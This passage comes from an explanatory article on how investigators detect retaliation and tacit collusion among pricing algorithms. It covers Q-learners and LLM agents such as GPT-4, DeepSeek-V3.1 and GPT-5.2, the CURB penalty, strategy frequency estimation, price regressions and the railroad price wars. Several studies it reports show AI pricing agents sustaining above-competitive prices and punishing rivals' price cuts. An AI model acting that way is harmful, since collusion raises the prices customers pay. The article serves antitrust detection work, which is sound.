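For example, suppose both firms charge 8 and earn 3 each. A firm that cut its price to 7.90 would earn 5.90. But it may have tried 7.90 earlier, when its rival charged less, and sold nothing. Each failed attempt lowers its estimate of what 7.90 earns by 10%, so between 12 and 19 failures bring the estimate from its starting value to below 3. Once both firms charge 8 and estimate that every other price earns less than 3, neither will try 7.90 again.

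The high prices disappeared when Asker and colleagues let each agent calculate what every price would have earned against its rival's actual price. All 100 runs then settled at 2.13, a Nash price, after about 105 periods. Telling the agents only that demand falls as price rises also kept every final price below 4.

Asker and colleagues then added memory of the last period's prices and a discount factor of 0.95. The table gives median final prices.

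| Agents | Update only the price charged | Update every price |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or foresight | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Memory but no foresight | 8.75 | Nash level |
| Memory and foresight | 10.00 | 6.25 |

The entry "Nash level" comes from a proof that agents that lack foresight and update every price can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. When agents updated only the price they charged, removing both memory and foresight still left about 78% of the rise above the highest Nash price, so most of that rise did not require a threat. Foresight made a clear difference when agents updated every price. An investigator can therefore learn more from removing foresight when the learning rule does not produce high prices by itself.

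The median of 6.25 still does not prove punishment. An agent that updates every price learns what a cut would earn immediately but rarely experiences what happens afterwards, so its estimate of the later consequences depends partly on its random starting values. When Asker and colleagues added experimentation, the median fell to 4.59.

Banchio and Mantegazza likewise found that coupling disappears when agents update all their estimates at the same speed. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) adds that, in the experiments by Asker and colleagues, coupling does not occur in the agents that update every price.

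High prices can also persist after an ablation because of the market's structure. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), removing memory and almost all foresight from generators' bidding agents did not consistently lower their bids. A plausible reason is that limited transmission capacity left some generators with little competition, so high bids were profitable even in the short run. An ablation therefore needs a benchmark for competitive bids in the specific market, since these may already be high.

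### Penalising retaliation

CURB, the safeguard proposed in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, targets retaliation directly. During training, it compares how often an agent charges each price after its rival has charged a low price and after its rival has charged a high one. The difference between these two distributions is

distance = ½ × the sum over all prices of |frequency after a low price − frequency after a high price|.

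The distance is 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. CURB subtracts a multiple of this distance from the agent's profit, so the agent learns from a lower reward when it reacts to its rival.

Two agents that never react to each other could still both settle on the monopoly price. CURB therefore also trains each agent on artificial experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. In the standard pricing game, the full method reduced the average profit index of Q-learners from 0.88 to 0.003.

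This near-total collapse is weaker evidence about the original agents than it seems, because the artificial experiences teach an agent that undercutting is profitable. That should also lower prices that were high because the agent had never learned this. The results for each component alone are more useful. The penalty only partly reduced the profit index, and the artificial experiences barely changed it.

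The researchers also trained agents with only the penalty, in a stronger version, and then forced a price cut on them. The rival did not follow the cut, whereas an untreated rival did. This result and the partial fall in profits suggest that responses to rivals helped sustain high prices, but that other causes contributed too.

The penalty also applies to ordinary best responses, so it does not isolate punishment. CURB filters out reactions in the wrong direction, but a best response goes in the same direction as punishment. Some of the effect could therefore come from suppressing normal competitive reactions during learning.

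The formal guarantee does not cover these experiments either, so the low prices are only an experimental finding. The proof requires a penalty weight at least as large as the range of possible profits. In this game that range is about 1 when monopoly profit is set to 1, but the main results used weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

### Retraining creates different agents

The main weakness of most of these ablations is that they train new agents, which may settle on a different equilibrium from the originals. Such ablations test what agents need in order to learn cooperation, which may differ from what the original agents do once they have learned it.

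If prices stay high when agents are retrained without memory, the original agents may still have relied on retaliation. The retrained agents may have got stuck at a high price because they stopped testing alternatives. Agents with memory and foresight also do not necessarily use them to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that their Q-learners' tables could represent a grim-trigger rule, but training did not produce one.

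A fall in prices can be just as misleading. Tran and Yu's deterred agents had used foresight in training only to learn to avoid their training partner's retaliation, and had not learned to retaliate themselves. When Tran and Yu removed foresight from the training, prices fell to the Nash level, which could be mistaken for evidence that the original agents were enforcing a cartel.

A better test of the original agents is to remove the ingredient without retraining them. With a frozen Q-learner, an investigator can force the rival to cut its price but show the Q-learner the rival's usual price. If the cut loses the rival money when the Q-learner can see it but makes money when the Q-learner cannot, the Q-learner's reaction made the cut unprofitable. If the cut loses money either way, the rival may be punishing itself, as in Courthoud's experiment. An investigator can make the same substitution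 in a language model's price history, although the model may detect that the prices no longer match its own sales.

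## Inferring strategies from logs of past play

The tests described so far require the investigator to run the agents, or at least to show them new histories. An investigator who has only a log of past moves can do neither, but can still calculate how probable the log would be under different strategies, and estimate which mix of strategies best explains the logs of many agents.

The simplest approach is to estimate an agent's memory-one probabilities by counting how often it cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. But this method gives no estimate for outcomes that never occurred in the log, and it misses longer patterns such as a two-round punishment. In 2011 the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced strategy frequency estimation, which compares complete strategies instead. They applied it to people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory,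 and researchers have since used it on learning algorithms.

### How strategy frequency estimation works

The method has four steps:

1. List the candidate strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect.
2. Assume that in each round a player makes the move its strategy prescribes with probability β, and the other move with probability 1 − β. A β of 1 means that players never make mistakes, and a β of one half means that they are tossing a coin.
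3. For each player and each candidate, count the moves that match the strategy and the moves that don't. The likelihood of the log is β multiplied by itself once for every match, times 1 − β once for every mismatch.
4. Find the value of β and the population shares of the candidates that make all the logs together most probable.

If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the likelihoods of one player's log under each strategy, the fourth step maximises

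the sum over players of ln(s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + …).

This assumes that each player keeps the same strategy in every game analysed, so researchers often discard early games, in which players are still learning.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against a rival that defects only in round 4, and the agent defects only in round 5. The table compares the agent's moves with three strategies, using C for cooperation, D for defection and a β of 0.9.

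| | Rounds 1–3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rounds 6–10 | Mismatches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's moves | C | D | C | C | | |
| Agent's moves | C | C | D | C | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | 0 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | 1 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | 5 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.000006 |

Tit-for-tat is about 59,000 times as likely as grim trigger to produce this log, because grim trigger mispredicts five moves. It is only nine times as likely as always cooperating, because those two strategies prescribe different moves only in round 5. The agent's defection in that round could have been retaliation, or an unconditional cooperator's mistake that happened to follow the rival's defection. The ratio of nine depends on β, and would be 99 if β were 0.99 and 1.5 if β were 0.6.

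If neither player ever defects, all three strategies prescribe cooperation in all ten rounds, and each has a likelihood of 0.35. Adding similar logs from more agents doesn't help, because the likelihood of the full set depends only on the combined share of the three strategies. A population of unconditional cooperators therefore fits exactly as well as a population of grim-trigger players. Estimation software may still report a particular split, but it will reflect the software's starting values, not the data.

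When the logs do contain defections, the method corrects for mistakes. Suppose 100 agents face the same rival, 60 of them respond as in the table, and 40 cooperate throughout. If the list contains only tit-for-tat and always cooperate, and β is fixed at 0.9, the method estimates that 62.5% of agents play tit-for-tat. About 56% of agents would then be tit-for-tat players that retaliated as intended, and about 4% would be unconditional cooperators that defected by mistake, which add up to the observed 60%. If the investigator also estimated β, its estimate would be 1, because every move would then match one of the two strategies perfectly, and the estimated share of tit-for-tat would fall to 60%.

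The likelihood for grim trigger depends on how the investigator defines the strategy. The version in the table defects forever after any defection, while the memory-one version defects only if someone defected in the previous round. The two are equivalent for a player that never makes a mistake, but the estimation allows for mistakes. The agent's cooperation in round 6 is a mistake under both versions. Both players cooperated in that round, so the memory-one version then prescribes cooperation again. It therefore has only one mismatch and a likelihood of 0.039, which is the same as for always cooperating and more than 6,000 times the likelihood of the version in the table.

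### Noise supplies the missing histories

Random mistakes can produce histories that would otherwise never occur. Suppose two players intend to cooperate but chance turns 5% of their moves into defections. In about 60% of ten-round games, at least one accidental defection will happen early enough for the other player to respond. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran laboratory games in which chance changed some of the players' moves.

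Some strategies still take many games to tell apart. A player using tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. With the same 5% error rate, only about 2% of ten-round games would include two accidental defections in a row by the partner with a round left for the player to respond. In the other games, tit-for-two-tats looks the same as unconditional cooperation.

Noise can also change the strategies that players use. In the noisy games that favoured cooperation, people cooperated in 63–77% of rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without noise. Players who know that a defection may be an accident have good reason to overlook it. GPT-4 behaved similarly when Akata and colleagues told it that partners can make mistakes. A strategy estimated from a noisy market may therefore be more lenient than the one the same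 agents would use in a less noisy market.

A reinforcement-learning agent explores during training, so its training logs naturally contain noise. But its strategy changes during training, which violates the assumption that the strategy is fixed. Late in training the strategy is more stable, but the agent rarely explores, so the log contains few informative deviations.

### When the true strategy is not on the list

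The investigator cannot list every possible strategy. Leaving aside the opening move, there are 16 deterministic strategies that depend on the last round, 65,536 that depend on the last two, and about 18 quintillion that depend on the last three. Any practical list leaves most of these out, and the method assigns an agent to whichever listed strategies resemble its play most.

A strategy missing from the candidate list can go unnoticed. For example, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift respond identically to a rival that defects only once. If the list includes only grim trigger, the method will label a win-stay lose-shift player in such a log as grim trigger, with a perfect fit. This error matters because a rival could end win-stay lose-shift's punishment by defecting once more, but could do nothing to end grim trigger's.

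Other omissions show up as a poor fit. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that Q-learners often learn a previously undocumented strategy called win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a ten-round log of this cycle, always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift each predict five of the ten moves correctly, and tit-for-tat predicts only the first. If the list held only these strategies, the estimate of β would fall to one half, a sign that none of them describes the agent.

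### Q-learners compared with people

Kasberger and colleagues compared people and Q-learners in the same twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The versions combined three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). In every version, each player earned 25 if both defected, and if only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each version. For the human data, they ran new laboratory sessions with 240 people for four versions and used earlier experiments for the other eight.

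A Q-learner that remembers one round faces only four situations, so the researchers read its strategy directly from its Q-table. They used strategy frequency estimation for people and for Q-learners with longer memories. They also ran it on the one-round Q-learners, and the results were consistent with the Q-tables. This is evidence that the method works when the list of candidate strategies contains the right ones.

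When the discount factor was at least 0.9 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was at least 40, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83–95% of the strategies estimated for people. The one-round Q-learners cooperated mainly through win-stay lose-shift and win-shift lose-shift, with some tit-for-tat and almost no grim trigger. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected the hypothesis that the strategies people use were enough to describe the algorithms. An investigator who used a list of strategies from the human experiments would therefore have misdescribed many of these agents.

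The difference affects whether anyone is enforcing cooperation. Win-shift lose-shift was the most common strategy when mutual cooperation paid 48 and the discount factor was at least 0.9. Two agents using it alternate between cooperating and defecting, but neither deters the other from defecting. A player that always defected against it would average 37.5 points a round, compared with 36.5 from alternating.

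Kasberger and colleagues trace win-shift lose-shift to the learning process. While both agents keep defecting, each may come to estimate that it would earn more by cooperating after mutual defection. If they switch at about the same time, both earn 48 and the estimate rises further. When the researchers made the agents keep exploring in at least 5% of rounds, the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

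Even a full table of an agent's responses does not determine how to classify the agent. Some Q-learners had learned grim trigger's responses but ended training in a situation other than mutual cooperation, so they defected in every round, and a log would show only those defections. The researchers counted them as always defecting because the two strategies produce the same behaviour from that starting point.

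The Q-learners above each trained with one fixed partner. When the researchers instead rematched them within larger groups, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main way of cooperating. So the near-absence of grim trigger probably comes from training with a fixed partner rather than from Q-learning in general.

Win-stay lose-shift also appears in pricing, where the most successful Q-learners in Werner's (2025) *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* learned it. Two or three firms chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and sixty customers, each willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheapest firm. In a two-firm market, each firm earns 120 a period when both charge 4, and a firm that cuts its price to 3 earns 180. If its rival responded with a single period at the competitive price of 1, where each firm earns 30, the cut would not pay at Werner's discount factor of 0.95.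 This short punishment could therefore sustain the monopoly price of 4.

Werner could read this strategy from the Q-learners' tables. An authority that has only the prices might see one cut followed by one price drop, or no cut at all. Its list of candidate strategies should at least include win-stay lose-shift, which was also common in den Boer and colleagues' two-price game.

Average cooperation is a poor guide to which strategy a player is using. People cooperated more than the standard Q-learners in all twelve of Kasberger and colleagues' games, and the difference was significant in eight. In Werner's two-firm markets, by contrast, pairs of algorithms colluded more than pairs that included at least one person.

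### Regressing an agent's price on its rival's

When agents choose from a wide range of prices, a list of complete strategies becomes impractical. Researchers often use a regression instead, to estimate how far an agent's price follows its rival's previous price:

price = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price + error.

A positive b means the agent tends to charge less after its rival charges less, and more after its rival charges more. A larger a means changes in the agent's price last longer.

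Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, estimated this equation for pairs of GPT-4 agents in the standard pricing game. The agents could see past prices but were not told the demand formula. The researchers used two prompts, both asking for maximum long-run profit. One, here called the profit prompt, included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability. The other, here called the undercutting prompt, included the statement that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the Nash level under both prompts and higher under the profit prompt.

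Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 periods. The researchers dropped the first 100 periods, split the rest into separate pairs of consecutive periods, and gave each firm in each run its own constant. This left 2,100 observations per prompt. Under the profit prompt, b was 0.103 and a was 0.484. If the rival cut its price by 0.10 for one period, the agent's price would be about 0.010 lower in the next period, 0.005 lower in the one after, and so on.

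Fish and colleagues read b as the strength of rewards and punishments and a as their persistence. Under the undercutting prompt, b was only 0.022 and a was only 0.280, so they concluded that the agents with higher prices also used a steeper reward-punishment scheme. They described the pattern only as consistent with such a scheme, and they analysed the agents' written plans in addition to running the regression.

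The regression alone is weak evidence for this reading. The two values of b differ by about 1.7 standard errors, so the steeper response under the profit prompt could be due to chance. Both values are small. In Tran and Yu's example of a 10% cut from 1.81, the deviator still profited unless its rival cut its own price by more than about 0.43 for each unit of the deviator's cut. A response of 0.10 that faded over a few periods would probably not deter anyone. However, an average can hide a sharp response to large cuts if the agent ignores the many small price changes in the log.

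The difference between the prompts also failed to replicate when *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran the same regression on another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column of the table gives b/(1 − a), the eventual response to a permanent price cut of one unit.

| Agent and prompt | Rival's last price (b) | Own last price (a) | Eventual response |
|---|---|---|---|
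| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.103 | 0.484 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.022 | 0.280 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.077 | 0.919 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.165 | 0.829 | 0.96 |

As with GPT-4, DeepSeek's prices were higher under the profit prompt, but its immediate response to the rival was larger under the undercutting prompt. Average prices under the undercutting prompt were below the Nash level, so the more responsive agents had no high price to maintain. The eventual responses are almost the same under both prompts and suggest nearly full matching. But two prices that drift together for any reason can produce the same numbers, so these responses are weaker evidence of matching than they seem. Garra also cautions that the agents settled on stable prices early, so the estimates may mostly reflect the persistence of those prices.

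### A positive coefficient without punishment

Tran and Yu object that ordinary best response also makes b positive. They calculate that best response alone would produce a coefficient between 0.04 and 0.43, depending on the prices in the run. One of the two GPT-4 values is within this range and the other is below it.

They then repeated the protocol with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and changed the objective so that only current profit counted. This myopic agent had no reason to punish, but its b was 0.21, twice GPT-4's value under the profit prompt. With the original long-run objective, the same model's b was 0.07.

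The researchers also forced 10% price cuts on several of these agents' rivals, so the regression can be compared with a direct test. The last two columns give the agent's price reduction per unit of the forced cut and the reduction expected from a best responder.

| Agent | Regression coefficient (b) | Response to forced cut | Best-response baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, myopic | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
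| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 |

GPT-5.2 and the myopic agent had almost the same coefficient, but only GPT-5.2 responded to the forced cut more strongly than a best responder would. The model with the largest coefficient, gpt-oss-120b, responded about as much as a best responder would. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b had roughly the same coefficient as GPT-4 and barely responded to the forced cut. GPT-4 may still have punished price cuts, since Tran and Yu did not test it, but its coefficient is not good evidence that it did.

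An investigator might do better by separating price cuts from price rises, since a firm has no reason to punish a rival for charging more. Tran and Yu ran this regression on GPT-5.2's ordinary play. For each unit of a rival's price change, the agents moved their own price in the same direction by 0.44 after a cut and 0.18 after a rise. This is the pattern one would expect if they matched cuts, but with only eight sessions the difference was not statistically significant. A myopic version of GPT-5.2 followed cuts by 0.26 per unit, and there were too few rises to compare.

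Even a clear difference between a player's responses to a rival's price cuts and rises would not be a reliable test. A tit-for-tat player follows rises as readily as cuts, so it can enforce high prices without this asymmetry. Q-learners in the pricing game cut their prices after both, which could look like a weak response to the rival in a regression.

The regression cannot estimate b if prices never change. Prices stayed constant for Tran and Yu's deterred agents and for the enforcers that charged the same steady price. They also stayed constant for the Qwen3-8B agents that Tran and Yu had told to punish, so b was undefined even for agents that clearly punished a forced cut. The more effective a threat is, the fewer price cuts the log will contain. Prices in real industries usually change, and economists have used those changes to fit models in which a market switches between cooperation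 and price wars.

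## Price wars and retaliation in market data

Economists who study real markets can rarely force a price cut and watch what follows, so they look for periods in which prices collapse and later recover, and try to work out whether the firms were punishing one another. A threat of punishment that works perfectly is never carried out, so economists also have to explain why price wars happen at all. The two best-known explanations differ on when price wars should happen.

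### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that see the market price but not each other's output. Demand varies at random, so a low price can mean that a rival overproduced, or only that customers bought less. The firms follow a fixed rule:

1. Each firm produces its share of a restricted total, which keeps the price high.
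2. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, every firm switches to its Cournot output, the amount it would choose in equilibrium if the game lasted a single period. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, whatever prices do in the meantime.
3. The firms then return to the restricted output.

A firm that secretly produces more earns extra profit now but makes a war more likely. Write F for the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a cooperative period, c for a firm's average profit in such a period, and n for its average profit during a war. If cooperation resumes T periods after the trigger, the firm's expected discounted profit is

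n/(1 − δ) + (c − n)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ) × F).

The first term is what the firm would earn if nobody ever cooperated. The second is the extra value of cooperation, which shrinks as price wars become more frequent or longer. Overproducing raises both c and F. The scheme deters overproduction if the agreed output gives the firm the highest total.

Green and Porter illustrate the model with a weekly F of 2.5% and a T of 11 weeks, close to the estimates for a railroad cartel discussed below. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average and each price war lasts ten, so the firms are in a price war a fifth of the time even if they all keep the agreement. With a weekly δ of 0.999, the wars reduce the extra profit from cooperating by about a fifth.

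The firms in the model respond to low prices with a price war, even though every firm can work out that nobody cheated. They do this because members would have no reason to hold back output if the cartel excused low prices.

In this model, repeated price wars hold the cartel together. Economists had often read them as a sign that a cartel kept failing, which suggested that regulators could leave the market alone. The wars let an investigator see how firms behave once punishment begins. But the firms are responding to a bad signal, and an actual deviation may affect that signal only slightly.

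In *Problem Set 5 Solutions*, Orzach (2022) works through an example in which two firms choose quantities. The price minus cost equals a random number between 0 and 12, less the firms' total output. If each firm produces 1.5, each earns 4.5 on average. At the Cournot output of 2, each earns 4. If the firms learn the random number after each period, they can calculate each other's output, and the threat of a permanent return to Cournot deters every deviation once the discount factor δ reaches about 0.53.

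If they never learn the number, they can be certain that one of them cheated only when the price falls below −3, which cannot happen while both produce 1.5. An extra 0.1 units of output would push the price that low less than 1% of the time, so deterring small deviations requires a δ of about 0.97. Tran and Yu's traders had the same problem when they could see only the total of all orders.

### Lower prices in booms

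*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) instead assumes that firms can see both demand and each other's behaviour. Undercutting is then more tempting when demand is high, because the immediate gain is larger while the future punishment stays the same.

For example, suppose that two firms with no costs sell identical products and δ is 0.5. At a price p, customers buy 10 − p units in an ordinary period and 12 − p in a boom, and both are equally likely. In an ordinary period the monopoly price is 5 and each firm earns 12.5. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market and gains another 12.5. If its rival then prices at cost forever, the firm that undercut loses 12.5 in every later period. That loss is worth 12.5 today, so the threat is just strong enough to deter undercutting.

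In a boom the monopoly price is 6, and a firm would gain 18 by undercutting it, so the threat of retaliation is no longer enough to deter undercutting. The firms can make the threat sufficient again by lowering their boom price to about 2.68, which returns total profit to 25 and reduces the gain from undercutting to 12.5.

When the price falls by nearly half in periods of strong demand, the firms in this model are cooperating as well as they can, though an outsider might call it a price war. No firm ever carries out the threatened punishment. In Green and Porter's model, low prices are the punishment and follow weak demand, while in Rotemberg and Saloner's they are a way to avoid punishment and coincide with strong demand.

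### A railroad cartel with a hidden switch

The standard test case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when American cartels were still legal. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official price every week and had people count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The railroads could therefore see one another's traffic but not any secret discounts, as Ellison (2022) explains in a lecture. This reverses Green and Porter's assumption that firms see the price but not one another's quantities, although an unusual market share can raise suspicion just as a low price can.

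Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars. He had 328 weeks of data and used two equations:

ln Q = α₀ − α₁ ln P + α₂ × Lakes + u₁

ln P = β₀ + β₁ ln Q + β₂ × I + u₂

The first equation describes demand. Q is the amount of grain shipped, P is the official price, and the elasticity α₁ is the percentage by which shipments fall when the price rises by 1%. "Lakes" equals 1 when ships could cross the Great Lakes, a cheaper route that froze in winter. The second equation describes how the railroads set prices. I equals 1 in a cooperative week and 0 in a price war. The terms u₁ and u₂ are random influences.

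The second equation follows from a general pricing rule,

(P − marginal cost)/P = θ/α₁,

where marginal cost is the cost of carrying one more unit. The conduct parameter θ is 0 if the price equals marginal cost and 1 if the railroads price like a monopolist. When θ rises, the price goes up by a fixed percentage at any given cost, which adds a constant, β₂, to its logarithm.

Prices and quantities affect each other, so estimating the demand equation or the pricing equation requires a variable that shifts only the other one. The freezing of the lakes helps estimate the pricing equation because it changes demand for rail transport without directly changing how the railroads set prices. The start of a price war helps estimate demand because it changes prices without changing how much grain shippers want to move at a given price.

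Porter estimated the model in two ways. He first took I from trade-press reports of price wars. Then he treated I as unknown, gave every week the same probability of being cooperative, and found the parameter values that made the observed prices and quantities most probable. This second method, a switching regression, also gives the probability that any given week was cooperative. *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information* (Lee and Porter, 1984) develops a version that uses the press reports as evidence but allows them to be wrong.

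A simplified calculation shows how the classification works. Suppose that prices centre on 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price-war weeks, with a typical spread of 15% around each, and that 72% of weeks are cooperative. A week with a price of 24 cents then has a 98% chance of being cooperative. At 20 cents the chance is 39%, which is too uncertain to classify the week with confidence.

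The table gives estimates of how much higher prices were in cooperative weeks, with the amount of grain shipped held constant. The last two rows come from a replication, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013). Mariuzzo and Walsh also used an 1893 Senate report, which Porter did not use, to identify the weeks when the cartel charged the rate recommended to all railroads.

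| How cooperative weeks were identified | Estimate of β₂ | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-press reports, Porter | 0.38 | 46% |
| Hidden switch, Porter | 0.545 | 72% |
| Hidden switch, replication | 0.627 | 87% |
| Senate report, replication | 0.420 | 52% |

Porter rejected the hypothesis that there had been no switch, and he estimated that about 28% of weeks were in price wars. The model with a hidden switch also fitted prices far better than the one based on press reports, with an R² of 0.86 instead of 0.32. The better fit is limited evidence for the hidden switch, since a method that may label any low-price week a price war is bound to explain prices well. The comparison also depends on assuming normally distributed errors. Ellison points out that without this assumption, two pricing rules are indistinguishable from one rule with unusually distributed errors.

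Other evidence makes the switch convincing. The official price was between 30 and 40 cents before the first war, then dropped to 16 from one week to the next. No plausible change in costs would halve the price of moving grain so suddenly. The Senate report records 251 weeks of adherence to the recommended rate, which is close to the 246 cooperative weeks that Mariuzzo and Walsh obtained with Porter's method and well above the 203 implied by the trade press.

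The railroads alternated between high and low prices. Porter's model does not establish whether the low prices were a punishment, because it treats each week's regime as a random draw and does not explain why price wars start.

### What set off the wars

In the working-paper version of *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) took the railroad data as support for their own theory. The worst years for the cartel, 1881, 1884 and 1885, were also the years with the largest rail shipments. A price war would itself increase shipments, so they looked at causes of demand outside the railroads' control. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. The lakes were closed equally long in 1883 and 1884, but the harvest was 12% smaller in 1883, and only 1884 had a price war.

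Seven annual observations are thin support, especially when a second variable is needed to explain the one that does not fit. That variable also creates a new problem, because 1881 had by far the smallest harvest and the cartel was in a price war for much of that year.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, returned to the weekly data. He changed Porter's model in two ways. An unexpected rise in demand could now last for several weeks, and the chance of cooperating next week could depend on what had happened this week:

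probability of cooperating next week = e^(γW)/(1 + e^(γW)).

W contains the variables that might affect whether the cartel cooperates next week, including whether it is cooperating now, and γ measures their influence. The estimates imply that a cooperating cartel had about a 97% chance of cooperating the following week, while a cartel at war had about a 7% chance of returning to cooperation. On average, cooperation lasted around 38 weeks and a war around 14. Green and Porter's theory predicts sustained wars like these, but Porter's model could not have established them because it treated each week as an independent draw.

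Ellison then added events that could have made the railroads suspect cheating. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, but the effect was only marginally significant. Unexpected changes in total demand also seemed to matter, but Ellison's later accounts conflict on the direction. His lecture slides (Ellison, 2022, *Dynamic Competition*) list low demand as the trigger, while in the lecture itself he named high demand. Low demand would match the original theory, but high demand would also make sense for this cartel, because a surge in traffic might result from secret discounts.

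Mariuzzo and Walsh also conclude that outside surprises started the wars, in their case unexpected movements in New York grain prices. They found no role for the market shares of individual railroads. Ellison found little evidence for Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction that wars are more common in booms.

The most important result for detecting deterrence is that the triggers were too weak to deter cheating. Ellison estimated that cheating would have gained a railroad a good deal of traffic while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so the railroad would have done better to cheat. Some railroads may have reached the same conclusion, because he also found weeks when demand was suspiciously high for the official price, a sign of secret price cuts.

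Fink may have been too slow to punish. He may also have reacted to something that Ellison's variables capture only roughly, or a war may have begun in secret a week before the official price fell. With only 8 to 11 wars in the data, we cannot tell which explanation is right. Ellison says he could have assumed the trigger was strong enough to deter cheating and looked for the trigger that best fitted this assumption, as later researchers have done in other markets. That can help to find a plausible trigger, but the analysis then assumes deterrence instead of testing for it.

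A price war may also be a fight over how to divide the market, or the end of a cartel that its members later rebuilt. Prices look much the same in each case, but business records can help distinguish them. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* uses the documents of an American bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 to assess repeated-game explanations of its price wars. The minutes of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American refiners, are an even richer source.

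### Estimating how competitive prices are

Many markets have no price wars, so economists often try to estimate θ from ordinary changes in demand. The main obstacle is that they rarely know firms' marginal costs. A high price could reflect market power or high costs, and economists can't always tell which from how prices respond when demand grows.

The table compares a monopolist that has no costs with competitive firms whose marginal cost equals the quantity Q that they sell in total.

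| Demand | Monopolist | Competitive firms |
|---|---|---|
| P = 10 − Q | Price 5, quantity 5 | Price 5, quantity 5 |
| P = 12 − Q | Price 6, quantity 6 | Price 6, quantity 6 |
| P = 15 − 2Q | Price 7.50, quantity 3.75 | Price 5, quantity 5 |

Demand grows from the first row to the second, and the two industries behave identically. In the third row, customers are less sensitive to price, although they would still buy 5 units at a price of 5. The monopolist therefore raises its price, while the competitive firms have no reason to change theirs. Bresnahan (1982) showed that such changes in the slope of demand can identify θ even when costs are unknown.

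The estimates can still be sensitive to the choice of model. If the railroads charged marginal cost during price wars, then θ in cooperative weeks is α₁ × (1 − e^(−β₂)). Porter's estimates, with an elasticity of about 0.8, give a θ of 0.34, roughly the value expected if each railroad had chosen its quantity independently, without collusion. But an elasticity below 1 is odd for a cartel, because a monopolist facing such demand could always earn more by raising its price. Ellison's version of the model, using the same price data, gives an elasticity of 1.8 and a θ of about 0.85, close to monopoly.

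In his solutions, Orzach re-estimates the railroad model with a linear demand curve instead of one in logarithms. He finds that the price difference between cooperation and price war falls from 54% to 24%. One term of the pricing equation implies a θ of 0.19 and another implies −1.79, which he says makes no sense.

Corts (1999), in *Conduct Parameters and the Measurement of Market Power*, raised the more basic objection that the method measures how much margins change with demand, which may not reflect how high margins are on average. The two agree if firms behave according to a fixed θ. They can differ greatly if firms collude under threat of retaliation, because the highest price they can sustain then depends on how tempting it is to undercut.

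The earlier example of collusion over booms shows how large the error can be. The firms sell 5 units at a price of 5 in ordinary periods and about 9.32 units at 2.68 in booms. An economist who assumes constant marginal cost would fit a line through these two points and take its slope, −0.54, as the estimate of θ. That estimate suggests that the firms compete even more aggressively than firms that price at cost. Yet they charge the monopoly price half the time and price well above cost in every period. An economist who knew that costs were zero would estimate θ as 1 in ordinary periods and 0.29 in booms.

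Corts's objection matters most when firms use punishment strategies and less when their conduct is stable. Genesove and Mullin (1998) tested the method on American sugar refining from 1890 to 1914, where the simple technology makes costs known, and found that it understated θ somewhat but performed reasonably well.

More recent work tends to compare complete models of behaviour instead of estimating θ. In *Testing Firm Conduct*, Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating the margin that each of two models implies and subtracting it from the price to get an implied cost. The next step is to check whether that cost moves with things that should not affect it, such as the characteristics of competing products. The model whose implied costs move less with these outside factors fits better, even if neither model is exactly right. Duarte and colleagues also provide a check on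 whether the outside factors are informative enough to separate the two models. When they applied it to supermarket yogurt, some commonly used factors were not informative enough.

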